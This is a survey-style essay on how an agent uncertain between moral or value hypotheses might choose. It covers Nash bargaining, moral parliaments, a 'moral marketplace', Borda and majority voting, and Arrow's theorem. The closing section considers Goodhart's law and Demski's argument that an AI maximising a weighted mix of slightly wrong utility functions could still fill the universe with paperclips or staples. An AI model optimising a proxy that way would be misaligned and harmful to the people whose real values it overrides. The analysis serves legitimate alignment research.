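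The last candidate applies when the agent has something to divide, such as money or time. The agent assigns each hypothesis a share proportional to its credence, and the disagreement point is the outcome of spending each share on whatever is best under that hypothesis. The choice of disagreement point changes how Lloyd's banker, who has 60% credence in the health hypothesis, divides the budget. When value under that hypothesis rises with the square root of the donation, measuring gains from the worst outcome gave health charities 43% of the budget. With the random dictator as the disagreement point, they get about half, because under the health hypothesis a 60% chance of the whole budget is only as good as receiving 36% of it for certain. With a 60–40 split of the money as the disagreement point, they get 60%, because no other division is better under both hypotheses.

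Lloyd sees no reason why the division should depend on how risk-averse each hypothesis is, and counts this in favour of the proportional share. Lloyd also disagrees with Greaves and Cotton-Barratt about how to choose a disagreement point. They would accept any reasonably natural point that makes the rule's recommendations satisfactory, while Lloyd derives the point from the idea that each hypothesis is entitled to a fair share. A designer who follows Greaves and Cotton-Barratt needs to know in advance which recommendations are satisfactory, which is hardest in the unfamiliar cases where the agent most needs a rule. Lloyd's approach avoids this problem, but it assumes that a hypothesis's probability should give it something like ownership.

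### Counting credence twice

When the random dictator is the fallback, credence affects the weighted Nash rule in two ways, through the exponents and through the disagreement point. The table separates these two effects in the three-option example. "Equal exponents" means Nash's original product, which gives every hypothesis the same weight.

| Rule | Credence 0.6 in hypothesis 1 | Credence 0.9 in hypothesis 1 |
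|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome, equal exponents | C | C |
| Worst outcome, credences as exponents | C | 67% A, 33% C |
| Random dictator, equal exponents | 5% A, 95% C | 76% A, 24% C |
| Random dictator, credences as exponents | 12% A, 88% C | 84% A, 16% C |

With credence 0.9 in hypothesis 1, using credence to set both the exponents and the random-dictator fallback leaves hypothesis 2 with an expected utility of 1.1, barely more than the 1 it would get from the random dictator. Using credence only in the exponents leaves it with 2.3. Between people, bargaining power and fallback position can differ, because a skilled negotiator may own very little. Inside the agent, both come from credence, so a designer who uses it twice needs an argument for giving it both roles.

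Equal exponents would avoid the double counting but would make the rule sensitive to how finely the designer divides the hypotheses. If two identical copies with credence 0.3 each replace hypothesis 1, the random dictator lottery is still worth 6 and 4, but the product now includes the gain under hypothesis 1 twice, so the probability of A rises from 5% to 17%. For an agent with many near-identical hypotheses, this sensitivity seems worse than counting credence twice. Using credences as exponents and measuring gains from the worst undominated outcome avoids both problems.

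### An internal parliament

In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a less formal model, developed with Toby Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the decision-maker does what the parliament decides. Under ordinary majority voting, if one theory had 51% of the delegates, they would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes always wins.

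In Bostrom's example, someone has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The parliament would mostly serve the person's own interests, but the utilitarian delegates could give up influence on other matters to get their way on the one they care about most. The person might donate part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly. Bostrom calls the model a kind of metaphor that leaves much open.

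Newberry and Ord use the name "proportional chances voting" for the procedure that the delegates believe is in use. Before a vote, delegates can trade votes across motions, propose new options or agree to back a compromise. If they make no deals and all vote for their favourites, the result is the random dictator lottery, so this lottery is the parliament's disagreement point.

In the three-option example, 60 delegates represent hypothesis 1 and 40 represent hypothesis 2. Voting for their favourites would give them a lottery worth 6 to the first group and 4 to the second, while C is worth 7 to both, so they all have a reason to vote for C. If they bargained to the Nash lottery of 88% C and 12% A, 88 delegates would vote for C and 12 for A, and the plurality step would still select C. If C were not available, the two groups would have nothing to trade and A would win by 60 votes to 40. The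 40 delegates would have been bargaining as if their favourite had a 40% chance of being selected, when under plurality it had none.

In Newberry and Ord's example of Kira's dinner, 40 delegates favour the pork pie, 30 the linguine and 10 the curry. The other 20 forbid pork but accept either of the other two meals. Newberry and Ord admit that the example lacks the numbers for a formal answer, but they expect the parliament to choose the curry. Three of the groups strongly oppose the pie, one strongly opposes the linguine, and none strongly opposes the curry.

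That prediction seems doubtful if the parliament meets only about this dinner. The curry is the worst of the three meals under the human-welfare view, so that view's 40 delegates would be giving up a 40% chance of their favourite for their last choice. They may have less at stake than the delegates who care about animals, but the parliament is supposed to work without comparing stakes between hypotheses. The delegates who believe in the lottery also have no reason to unite against the pie, since its chance is 40% however the other 60 votes fall. If the 20 who forbid pork all vote for the curry, the pie gets 40 votes and the other meals get 30 each. The plurality step then selects the pie, which is wrong under views with 60% of Kira's credence.

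A deal is easier to find when the parliament considers other decisions too. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) describes someone who would like to eat meat, but has 40% credence in a view on which factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% in a view that permits it. Plant rejects both dividing the plate between meat and salad and holding a lottery, because neither accounts for how much is at stake under each view. Plant thinks the better deal is salad tonight in return for something that matters more under the permissive view, such as extra charity work later. This works without a common scale because it only requires comparing tonight's meal with the later concession within each view. But the answer then depends on which decisions the designer groups together.

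The procedure matters just as much. Newberry and Ord note that other procedures would turn the parliament into rules it was meant to improve on. Giving all power to the largest party produces the favourite-theory rule, and having delegates score the options on a common scale produces expected utility. Newberry and Ord suggest that fully specifying the parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

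### The moral marketplace

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) uses a market model. It builds on Plant's earlier essay and Lloyd's property rights theory. Each theory has an imaginary representative who owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. Representatives may spend their shares as they like or sign contracts with each other, and they sign only if both expect to do better than by acting alone. When there is nothing to gain from a contract, as with the banker's two causes, the person divides the money in proportion to credence.

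The authors' Procreation example shows why contracts are necessary. Jane wants to give away her savings and is evenly divided between total utilitarianism, under which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, under which creating anyone is gravely wrong. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or malaria nets. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to each, the value of her donation is

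- 10f − 10c + 3m under total utilitarianism
- −10f + 10c + 3m under anti-natalism

At the disagreement point, each representative spends half the money on its favourite programme, and the two programmes cancel out, so the result is worth 0 under both theories. Spending everything on nets is worth 3 under both. No other division does better, because the product of the two expressions, 9m² − 100(f − c)², is largest, at 9, when all the money goes to nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the product with equal exponents, so credence affects the result only through the shares.

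Unequal credences shift the compromise towards the hypothesis with more credence. If Jane has 70% credence in total utilitarianism, acting separately is worth 4 under total utilitarianism and −4 under its rival. Spending all the money on nets would be worth only 3 under total utilitarianism, so its representative would refuse. The Nash solution gives about 34% of the money to the fertility programme and 66% to nets, which is worth 5.4 under total utilitarianism and −1.4 under its rival.

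Plant notes that deals may fail when the shares are very unequal. A representative with £1,000 may prefer to let an opponent with £1 cancel out a little of its work rather than put everything into a compromise. With the values in Procreation, though, a smaller deal would still help both. Each side could move £1 to nets, so that two pounds that would have cancelled each other out instead do some good under both theories.

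The Nash bargaining rule gives no guidance when one theory is indifferent between the options. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who can give his savings to a malaria charity or buy his dream car. Under the common-sense morality he mostly believes, both are fine. Under the philosopher Peter Singer's more demanding view, which he gives some credence, keeping the money is seriously wrong. No contract can produce a gain under the common-sense theory, so the Nash product is zero whatever George does. Kaczmarek and colleagues stipulate that he may either give everything or give only the share that belongs to Singer's view and spend the rest on the car.

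They regard this freedom as an advantage, because George's small doubt does not force him to give away everything he can spare. But giving everything is better under Singer's view and no worse under common-sense morality, so giving only the share is Pareto-dominated. A designer who wants the agent never to choose a dominated option must reject the stipulation. The agent would then have to follow the demanding view whenever the other views ranked the options equally, however little credence it had in the demanding view.

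### Choices that cannot be divided

Some decisions involve no resource to divide, or only one that is useless once divided. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' Mining Safari example, ten giraffes are trapped in shaft A of a flooding quarry and twenty canaries in shaft B. The agent is evenly divided between Singer's view, on which all animals with moral standing have equal status, and the philosopher Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary's life counts for less than a giraffe's (in this example, a quarter as much).

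| Action | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks in proportion to credence would kill every animal, the worst result under both views. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore use a lottery for the right to decide. Each representative's chance of winning equals the credence in its theory, and the representatives can sign contracts before the draw. Without a contract, there is an even chance of blocking A or B, which has an expected value of 15 under Singer's view and 7.5 under Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is worth 16 and 8, so both representatives gain by agreeing that whoever wins will block neither. This is also the Nash solution, even if the agent can choose lotteries. The choice is the same if the disagreement point is set at each theory's worst outcome,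 whether over the whole menu (0, 0) or only over undominated options (10, 5).

Their Trolley example has no such compromise. A runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless the agent pushes a man into its path, which would kill him. The agent has 10% credence in a theory that recommends pushing him and 90% in one that forbids it. No contract can benefit both representatives, so one of Kaczmarek and colleagues' two treatments is to hold the lottery, with a 10% chance that the agent kills the man. They note that Newberry and Ord would object that what an agent may do should not depend on a random draw, and that the agent might have to kill someone while 90% sure that doing so was wrong. Of the paper's three authors, one finds the lottery plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

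In their alternative treatment, the representatives bargain as if the lottery will take place, but the agent instead takes whichever action has the highest probability under their contracts. In Trolley, the agent leaves George alone. Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that this suits the purpose of such a theory, which is to recommend a definite action, but they leave open which treatment is better.

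Removing the draw causes a problem even when the representatives reach a deal. Suppose the agent's credence in Singer's view rises to 0.7 in Mining Safari. Without a contract, the lottery is worth 17 under Singer's view and 6.5 under Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is worth 16 and 8, so Singer's representative would no longer accept it. The Nash solution is to block neither shaft with probability 62.5% and shaft B with probability 37.5%, which is worth 17.5 and about 6.9. But an agent that always takes the most probable action would block neither shaft. Under Singer's view, which has 70% credence, that is worth 16, less than the 17 expected if its representative had refused to bargain. The parliament's plurality step can cause the same problem.

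The result also depends on whether the designer treats a resource as divisible. Lloyd also uses lottery tickets for indivisible resources, with a separate draw for each unit, and points out that the result approaches a proportional split as the units get smaller and more numerous. If the banker gives away 100 equal grants this way, health charities can expect about 60. If the agent instead takes the most probable action for each grant, health charities get all 100, although the same money would still be split 60–40 if it were treated as one divisible budget.

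Holding the draw is therefore the more consistent treatment for an agent that can safely use lotteries, but it sometimes means killing George. A designer could forbid lotteries over such acts, but deciding which acts are too serious to leave to chance is a value judgement, and the hypotheses may differ on it.

Lloyd's own theory replaces the Nash product with a rule that also works for hypotheses without von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. It considers only agreements that are at least as good as the fallback under every hypothesis and that no other agreement dominates. Under each hypothesis, an agreement's score is the fraction of these agreements that it equals or beats, and the rule picks the agreement whose lowest score is highest. In the three-option example with the random dictator fallback, these agreements range from a lottery with a 3/7 chance of A and a 4/7 chance of C, through C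 alone, to a lottery with a 1/7 chance of B and a 6/7 chance of C. The rule picks the midpoint, a lottery with a 1/7 chance of A and a 6/7 chance of C.

This calculation needs no utility numbers if each hypothesis ranks lotteries. But a hypothesis that ranks only the options, with A above C and C above B, does not determine whether C is better than a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B. If that lottery is the fallback, the agent cannot tell whether C improves on it, so it cannot identify the acceptable agreements.

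## How do voting rules treat hypotheses that only rank the options?

Voting rules need only each hypothesis's ranking of the options, while bargaining rules also depend on how much better one option is than another under each hypothesis. Voters in an election usually give only an order of preference, and no one measures how strongly they feel. An agent can hold the same kind of election among its hypotheses, with each hypothesis's credence as its number of votes.

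Some hypotheses may only rank the options. MacAskill and colleagues give Kant's ethics as a plausible example. On their reading, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask, even roughly, which of the two gaps is larger. Preferences between lotteries would normally settle which gap is larger, but only for a hypothesis that meets the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions. Kant's ethics violates at least the condition that excludes absolute prohibitions. Hypotheses designed to match common sense may violate the conditions too, because common sense does. In the Allais paradox, for example, many people make a pair of choices between gambles that no utility function can explain. An AI agent might also have only rankings if people have told it which options they prefer but not by how much.

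If a hypothesis only ranks the options, neither the weighted sum nor Nash bargaining gives an answer until someone chooses utilities for it, and that choice can change the result. Suppose hypothesis 2 in the three-option example only ranks B above C and C above A. Utilities of 10 for B and 0 for A fit this ranking with either 7 or 1 for C. If C gets 7, both rules pick C. If C gets 1, the weighted sum picks A, and Nash bargaining picks a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B.

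### The credence-weighted Borda rule

William MacAskill proposed in 2016 that an agent whose hypotheses only rank the options should use a version of the Borda rule. Under each hypothesis, an option gets one point for every option below it and loses one for every option above it. The agent multiplies each option's points under a hypothesis by its credence in that hypothesis, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total.

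| Option | Points under hypothesis 1 (credence 0.6) | Points under hypothesis 2 (credence 0.4) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | 0.4 |
| B | −2 | 2 | −0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A wins under the Borda rule, whereas Nash bargaining picked C. Since C is second in both rankings, its score is zero whatever the credences are, so it can never do better than tie. C's utility could be anywhere between 0 and 10 under both hypotheses without changing the Borda scores.

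For hypotheses that have utilities, MacAskill and colleagues prefer variance voting to Borda scoring. Variance voting rescales the hypotheses so that their utilities have the same variance (the average squared distance from their mean), then takes the weighted sum. In one of their examples, two theories are equally likely. The first assigns three options the values 10, 9 and 0, and the second assigns them 0, 90 and 100. Borda scoring declares a three-way tie, although the second option is nine tenths of the way from worst to best under both theories. The second theory's variance is 100 times the first's, so variance voting multiplies the first theory's values by 10 and picks the second option.

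The case for Borda is stronger when rankings are all the agent has. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a judge is very confident that a murder suspect is innocent, but a crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him today. She can convict him (A), order a retrial (B) or acquit him (C). She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks A above B above C, 34% in one that ranks B above C above A, and 31% in one that ranks C above B above A. The favourite-theory and favourite-option rules both select conviction. Borda scoring selects the retrial, which scores 0.68, against −0.08 for acquittal and −0.60 for conviction. This seems right, since the retrial is almost as likely as conviction to be the best option, and no theory ranks it last.

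### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

A majority rule would also choose the retrial. It compares the options two at a time, and one option beats another if the agent has more credence that it is better than that it is worse. The retrial beats conviction by 65 to 35 and acquittal by 69 to 31. An option that beats all the others is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet.

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. MacAskill and colleagues describe a manager, Jason, who is choosing between three job applicants and is unsure which of their attributes matter morally.

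| Credence | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | A, B, C |
| 0.3 | B, C, A |
| 0.4 | C, A, B |

Applicant A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 70 to 30. Whichever applicant Jason hires, he has more credence that a particular other one would have been better than worse. Majority rules need a further step to break such cycles. The Simpson-Kramer method, for instance, picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest, which here is C, because its only loss is by 60 to 40. Borda scoring also picks C, which scores 0.2, against 0 for A and −0.2 for B.

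Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that this difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. Translated from voters to hypotheses, and with the credences held fixed, it concerns four conditions:

- Whatever the rankings under the individual hypotheses, the rule produces an overall ranking of all the options, with no cycles.
- If one option is above another under every hypothesis, it is above it overall.
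- The overall order of two options depends only on how each hypothesis orders those two.
- No hypothesis is a dictator, meaning one whose strict preferences always become the overall ranking.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of hypotheses. Social choice theorists call the third condition independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) describes it as requiring that if each voter's preference between two candidates is the same in two elections, the results must agree on those two candidates.

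Comparing options by majority breaks the first condition because it can produce cycles. The favourite-theory rule breaks the last because the most probable hypothesis is a dictator for as long as it remains the most probable. Borda scoring breaks the third. Suppose the first ranking in Jason's case changes from A, B, C to B, A, C. No hypothesis changes its order of B and C, but B's score rises from −0.2 to 0.4 while C's stays at 0.2, so B now wins.

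It is disputed whether this loss is serious. Gendler reports that the economist Eric Maskin considers Arrow's conditions too strict and has proposed a weaker version of the third. Under Maskin's version, the overall order of two options has to stay the same only if each hypothesis keeps both their order and the number of options between them. Borda scoring satisfies this. In Jason's case, the change put A between B and C in the first ranking, so the weaker condition allows the result to change. But the weaker condition is reasonable only if the number of options between B and C is evidence of how much better B is, which critics of Borda deny.

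Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still applies when every hypothesis has a utility function but there is no common scale. Suppose that changing a hypothesis's units or zero point never affects the result, and that the overall order of two options depends only on the utilities of those two. For any hypothesis that ranks X above Y, we can choose the units and zero point so that X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0. The two utilities then carry no information except their order, so Arrow's theorem applies.

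A scale-free rule that responds to more than the order of the options must therefore let a third outcome affect how it compares two of them. In Nash bargaining, that outcome is the disagreement point. Under hypothesis 1, C is seven tenths of the way up only because B marks the bottom. If we remove B and measure gains from the worst remaining option, C becomes the worst option under hypothesis 1, and the Nash choice changes from C to a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. Borda is therefore no worse than Nash bargaining in violating Arrow's third condition, but it uses less information about each hypothesis.

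### What happens when credences change

Neither majority rules nor Borda satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, so choosing between them requires another criterion. MacAskill and colleagues choose mainly by how the rules respond to new evidence. Under their proposed condition, Updating Consistency, raising the credence in one hypothesis while lowering the credence in all the others proportionally should never make the result worse according to that hypothesis.

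Their example is a military commander who must take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction (A), bomb an ammunition factory (B), go in moderately armed (C) or go in heavily armed (D). She has credence in five moral views, then hears new arguments for the fifth.

| Credence before | Credence after | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| 5/16 | 5/20 | A, B, C, D |
| 3/16 | 3/20 | D, A, B, C |
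| 3/16 | 3/20 | D, A, C, B |
| 4/16 | 4/20 | B, C, D, A |
| 1/16 | 5/20 | C, D, B, A |

The Simpson-Kramer method picks D before the change and B afterwards. The last view ranks D above B, so evidence in favour of that view has led to a choice that is worse by its standards. Under Borda scoring, the choice improves by the last view's standards, from A, its worst option, to D, its second best. Hervé Moulin proved that every rule that always picks a Condorcet winner when there is one will sometimes respond to added votes by switching to an option that the added voters rank lower.

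Among familiar voting rules, only scoring rules avoid it. A scoring rule gives each position in a ranking a fixed number of points and adds them up. The favourite-option rule is a scoring rule that gives points only for first place, so the way the judge's theories rank the other options doesn't affect the result. MacAskill and colleagues single out Borda by adding a condition called Cancellation, which says that all the options tie if, for every pair of options, the agent thinks it equally likely that either one is better. Peyton Young proved that Borda is the only scoring rule that satisfies this condition.

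Cancellation is open to doubt. Suppose an agent has 50% credence in the ranking A, B, C and 50% in the reverse. Cancellation requires a three-way tie, but B might seem the sensible choice because it is never the worst. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this preference for B is a kind of risk aversion, and that an agent that is risk-neutral when it has utilities should be risk-neutral here too.

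*Impartial Ordinalism* (Nehring, 2023) gives a further reason for neutrality, which is that an agent with only rankings has no basis for defining risk aversion. B might be almost as bad as the worst option under both hypotheses, and nothing in the rankings makes that less likely than B being almost as good as the best.

### Equal steps in rank

Under Borda scoring, every step up a ranking is worth two points, whether the two options it separates are almost equally good or one of them is a catastrophe. The rule is therefore a weighted sum with positions in place of utilities. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, objects that equal steps are arbitrary, because a genuinely ordinal hypothesis fits infinitely many sets of numbers and gives no reason to prefer any of them. Tarsney admits that this is hard to prove, because equal steps are the most natural choice and Borda has some attractive formal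 properties, such as never picking an option that loses to every other by majority. The more damaging objection is that the result depends heavily on options that don't seem to matter. Tarsney thinks this dependence makes sense only if positions are a rough guide to hidden utilities.

In an example from Nehring, an agent has 99% credence in a hypothesis that ranks a first, b second, and 100 other options below them. It has 1% credence in a hypothesis that ranks b first, then the same 100 options, and a last. If each option gets one point for every option ranked below it, weighted by credence, b beats a by 100.01 points to 99.99, even though the agent is 99% sure that a is better. The 100 other options decide this result, although the agent has no reason to choose any of them, since both hypotheses rank them below b.

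MacAskill and colleagues have a partial answer, which they developed because duplicating an option can also change a Borda result. They give each option a size, with the sizes summing to 1, and score it by the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. Two near-copies share the original's size, so splitting an option doesn't change the result. In Nehring's example, b then wins only if the 100 other options make up more than 98% of the total. But the agent needs to know these sizes, and the hypotheses don't include them, just as they don't include an exchange rate between utilities. Tarsney doubts that anyone can define such sizes in a principled way without absurd results.

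Tarsney prefers the McKelvey uncovered set, a voting rule that uses majority comparisons rather than scores. Option X covers option Y if X beats Y, beats everything Y beats, and loses only to options that also beat Y. The agent may choose any option that no other option covers. In the three-option example, this leaves only A. In the commander's case, it allows A, B and D before the change in credences, and A, C and D afterwards. The change replaces B with C, the best option under the view that the new evidence supports, so here the rule avoids the perverse response of the Simpson-Kramer method.

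A defender of Borda can reply that the uncovered set often leaves the decision open. It allows Jason to hire any of the three applicants, although the three rankings are rotations of one another and the one that puts C first has the most credence. The defender can also accept that positions stand in for hidden utilities. If the agent thinks a hypothesis has unknown utilities between 0 and 1, and treats every set of values that fits the ranking as equally likely, then the expected gaps between neighbouring options are equal. Borda scoring therefore gives the same answer as expected utility. This is a reasonable defence for hypotheses whose utilities nobody has measured. It doesn't help with Kant's ethics if that has no utilities to estimate, and it assumes that the range from 0 to 1 means the same thing under every hypothesis.

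### Changing the weights

Nehring looks for a position between Borda and majority rule. The paper considers a single decision-maker who is unsure which ranking is right and knows nothing about strength of preference. Moral uncertainty is one application. The analysis is based on the margin of one option over another, which is the credence that it is better minus the credence that it is worse. If a has a larger margin than b against every option on the menu, Nehring takes this as a decisive reason to reject b. The same test applies to lotteries, using expected margins.

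The rules that pass this test are those that maximise a weighted average of an option's margins against all the options. Borda weights them equally, which is why 100 bad options can outweigh two good ones. An earlier paper, *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (Nehring 2018), proposes weighting the margin against each option by the credence that that option is best, so options that are never best get no weight. In the example with 99% credence, this rule picks a. It also agrees with Borda about the judge and about Jason. In the commander's case it moves from D to C, as the new evidence suggests it should. But it isn't a scoring rule, so the general argument for scoring rules doesn't guarantee that it will move the right way in other cases.

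An agent that doesn't want to choose weights can use a maximal lottery, which has an expected margin of at least zero against every option. For Jason, this gives A a 20% chance and B and C 40% each, even though B has the lowest Borda score.

In the three-option example, none of these weights can put C's average margin above A's. A's margin is 0.2 against both B and C, while C's is 0.2 against B and −0.2 against A. The case for C depends entirely on utilities, so an agent that has only rankings cannot make it.

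### Options that a hypothesis cannot compare

Some hypotheses don't supply a complete ranking. A hypothesis might hold that saving a great painting is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as saving a rare species. Borda scoring can impose an order that such a hypothesis doesn't imply. If a hypothesis ranks A above B but treats C as incomparable to both, A gets 1 point, C gets 0 and B gets −1, which places C between A and B.

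Approval voting is a simpler alternative. The agent counts an option as approved under a hypothesis if the hypothesis ranks nothing above it, and picks the option approved under the hypotheses with the highest total credence. In the example, A and C are approved and B is not, and these approvals use only information already in the hypothesis.

The drawback is that the rule ignores everything ranked below the top. When rankings are complete and have no ties, this kind of approval voting is the same as the favourite-option rule, so it selects convicting the innocent man. If each theory's two best options counted as approved instead, the retrial would win with 100% approval, and so would C in the three-option example. But a ranking has no cutoff for acceptable options, so the designer would have to choose one, unless the hypothesis itself divides options into permissible and impermissible ones.

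### Mixing rankings with utilities

An agent may well hold some hypotheses that assign utilities to the options and others that only rank them. Tarsney distinguishes three ways to combine the two kinds, which amount to adding numbers to the rankings, reducing the utilities to rankings, or working in stages.

MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour converting each ranking into Borda scores, rescaling the scores and the utilities to the same variance, and taking the weighted sum. Hypotheses that already share a common scale are rescaled as a group to preserve the comparisons between them. In the three-option example, this method gives different answers depending on which hypothesis has utilities.

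| Hypothesis 1 (credence 0.6) | Hypothesis 2 (credence 0.4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities | Utilities | C |
| Utilities | Ranking only | C |
| Ranking only | Utilities | A |
| Ranking only | Ranking only | A |

The outcome depends on whether the agent knows that C is close to A under the more probable hypothesis. If it has only a ranking, Borda scoring puts C halfway between A and B, which is too low for C to win.

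The rescaling can give too much weight to a hypothesis that ranks many options as equal. Tarsney imagines a million options, of which all ten hypotheses rank the same hundred above the rest. Nine of the hypotheses rank the bad options in strict order, while the tenth ranks them all as equally bad. These ties reduce the variance of the tenth hypothesis's scores, so the rescaling magnifies the differences between its scores for the good options. Tarsney concludes that its top option would win even if it had only 1% credence. This is not quite guaranteed, since each step in its ranking of the good options counts about 58 times as much as a step in the others' rankings, which gives it about 37% of the total weight. That is still far too much for a hypothesis with 1% credence, especially when the cause is a disagreement about options that nobody would choose.

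Using only rankings avoids inventing information but can discard a lot of it. In another of Tarsney's examples, Alice has 49% credence in a theory that values only pleasure, 49% in one that also values beauty, and 2% in a theory that only ranks her two options. The first two theories agree on the value of pleasure, which gives them a common scale. On that scale, the second option is better by 1 under the first theory, and the first option is better by 100 under the second. The third theory ranks the second option higher. If Alice uses only rankings, this third theory breaks the tie, and she must choose the second option by 51 to 49.

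The losses can also add up across decisions. Suppose an agent has three equally likely hypotheses and faces three choices. In each choice, one option is worth 1 under two of the hypotheses and 0 under the third, while the other is worth 0 under those two and 10 under the third. A different hypothesis is in the minority each time. Any reasonable rule that uses only rankings takes the first option every time, for a total of 2 under each hypothesis. Taking the other option every time would total 10 under each.

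Tarsney tentatively prefers working in stages. The agent first groups the hypotheses that suit the same rule, such as those with a common scale, and combines each group into a single hypothesis with the group's total credence. In Alice's case, the first two theories together favour the first option, and their combined 98% credence outvotes the remaining 2%. Nash bargaining or variance voting could similarly combine a group of hypotheses that have utilities but no common scale.

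But this method violates Updating Consistency, as MacAskill and colleagues point out. Suppose an agent has credence 4/9 in a hypothesis that only ranks A above B above C. It has credence 2/9 in a second hypothesis, which gives A, B and C values of 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 in a third, which gives them 0, 10 and 20 on the same scale. Together, the second and third hypotheses favour C, and their combined credence of 5/9 wins the vote. If the agent then rules out the second hypothesis, the first and third have credences of 4/7 and 3/7, so the choice changes from C to A, even though the rejected hypothesis ranked A first.

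Tarsney replies that MacAskill's method has the same defect. Take three hypotheses, the first two of which share a common scale.

| Hypothesis | Credence before | Credence after | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1,000,000,000 |
| Second | 0.4 | 4/7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.3 | 3/7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The enormous penalty for C increases the variance of the first two hypotheses so much that, after rescaling, they have almost no influence on the choice between A and B, and B wins. If the agent rules out the first hypothesis, the penalty disappears and A wins, so rejecting a hypothesis that ranked A first has again helped A. Tarsney finds similar violations when the agent is also uncertain about facts and calculates each hypothesis's expected utilities before combining them. MacAskill and colleagues suggest averaging over facts and values together in that case,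 but this overrides any hypothesis that includes its own way of treating risk.

Updating Consistency is the main argument for Borda over majority rules when every hypothesis only ranks the options. The argument is weaker in mixed cases, where some hypotheses also supply utilities, because neither leading method for those cases satisfies the condition. The choice of method then depends more on which error the designer would rather risk. Adding numbers to a ranking can give an improbable hypothesis far too much influence, while working in stages can discard detailed utilities and keep only the order before the final vote. In the three-option example with utilities only for hypothesis 1, the staged method picks A because the final vote doesn't reflect how close C comes to A.

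## When do these rules choose differently from expected utility, and does that protect the true values?

One reason to give an AI agent several value hypotheses is safety. If its designers have only a rough idea of what it should value, an agent that maximises their best guess may do great harm wherever the guess is wrong. An agent that also has some credence in the true values might avoid the worst of these mistakes, but only if its decision rule gives those values enough influence.

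The danger of maximising a rough guess is an instance of Goodhart's law. People often measure a simple proxy for what they care about. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the examples of test scores for education and step counts for health. A proxy may follow the real goal closely in ordinary conditions, but the harder someone tries to raise it, the more likely they are to find ways that don't serve the goal.

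### Mixtures of wrong values

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that an agent could avoid this problem by properly representing its uncertainty about the goal. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, disputed this in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). Demski's first argument is the intuition that if a slightly wrong utility function is unsafe to maximise, a weighted sum of many such functions should be unsafe too, because the sum is also slightly wrong. The sum may be closer to the truth and so withstand more optimisation, but Demski expects it to fail about as badly in the end.

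The second argument is that a weighted sum doesn't guarantee the true utility function a share of the outcome. The function's weight only sets the rate at which the agent trades it against the others. Suppose that in the three-option example hypothesis 2 is true, the agent's credence in it is only 0.2, and the two sets of utilities happen to be comparable. The weighted totals are 8 for A, 7 for C and 2 for B, so the agent picks A, which is worth nothing under hypothesis 2. C would have been worth 7 under hypothesis 2 and only 3 less than A under hypothesis 1.

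Demski estimates that the true function needs a weight above one half to be sure of any consideration. We can check this by putting every hypothesis on a scale from 0 to 1. Let p be the credence in the true hypothesis and t the value of the chosen option under it. The true hypothesis's favourite option has a total of at least p. The chosen option's total is at most pt + (1 − p), because the other hypotheses can add no more than their combined credence. The chosen option can't have the lower total, so

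t ≥ 2 − 1/p

which guarantees nothing when p is one half or less. Even this threshold depends on the scale. When we multiplied hypothesis 2's utilities by 100, the weighted sum picked B, the worst option under a hypothesis with credence 0.6.

In the comments on the essay, Demski imagines an agent with 50% credence that it should maximise paperclips and 50% that it should maximise staples. Maximising the weighted sum doesn't require it to make half of each. The agent might look for an object that works as both, but if that object needs much more material, it will fill the universe with either paperclips or staples, whichever is more efficient to make.

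Suppose an agent has 51% credence in paperclips and 49% in staples, and its material would make 100 paperclips, 100 staples or 45 objects that serve as both. The expected value is 51 for paperclips, 49 for staples and 45 for dual-purpose objects, so an agent that maximizes expected utility makes only paperclips. Nash bargaining would use 51% of the material for paperclips and 49% for staples. If the same material made 55 dual-purpose objects, both rules would choose them.

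Real hypotheses about human values would overlap far more than these two, since each would have to fit the same evidence about what people want. Demski accepts that this makes the worst case less likely, but expects hypotheses learned from human feedback to tend to agree about plans like the ones people have judged and diverge on strange plans. There are many more strange plans, so a powerful search for the highest total score may well find one that scores very highly under most hypotheses and very badly under a few.

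Another commenter replied that the agent would ask its overseers before acting on such a plan, because the disagreement would make their answer valuable. Demski responded that this value is limited. At some point, asking more questions would lose more than the answers could gain, and the agent would then maximise over hypotheses that it can't tell apart with the available evidence.

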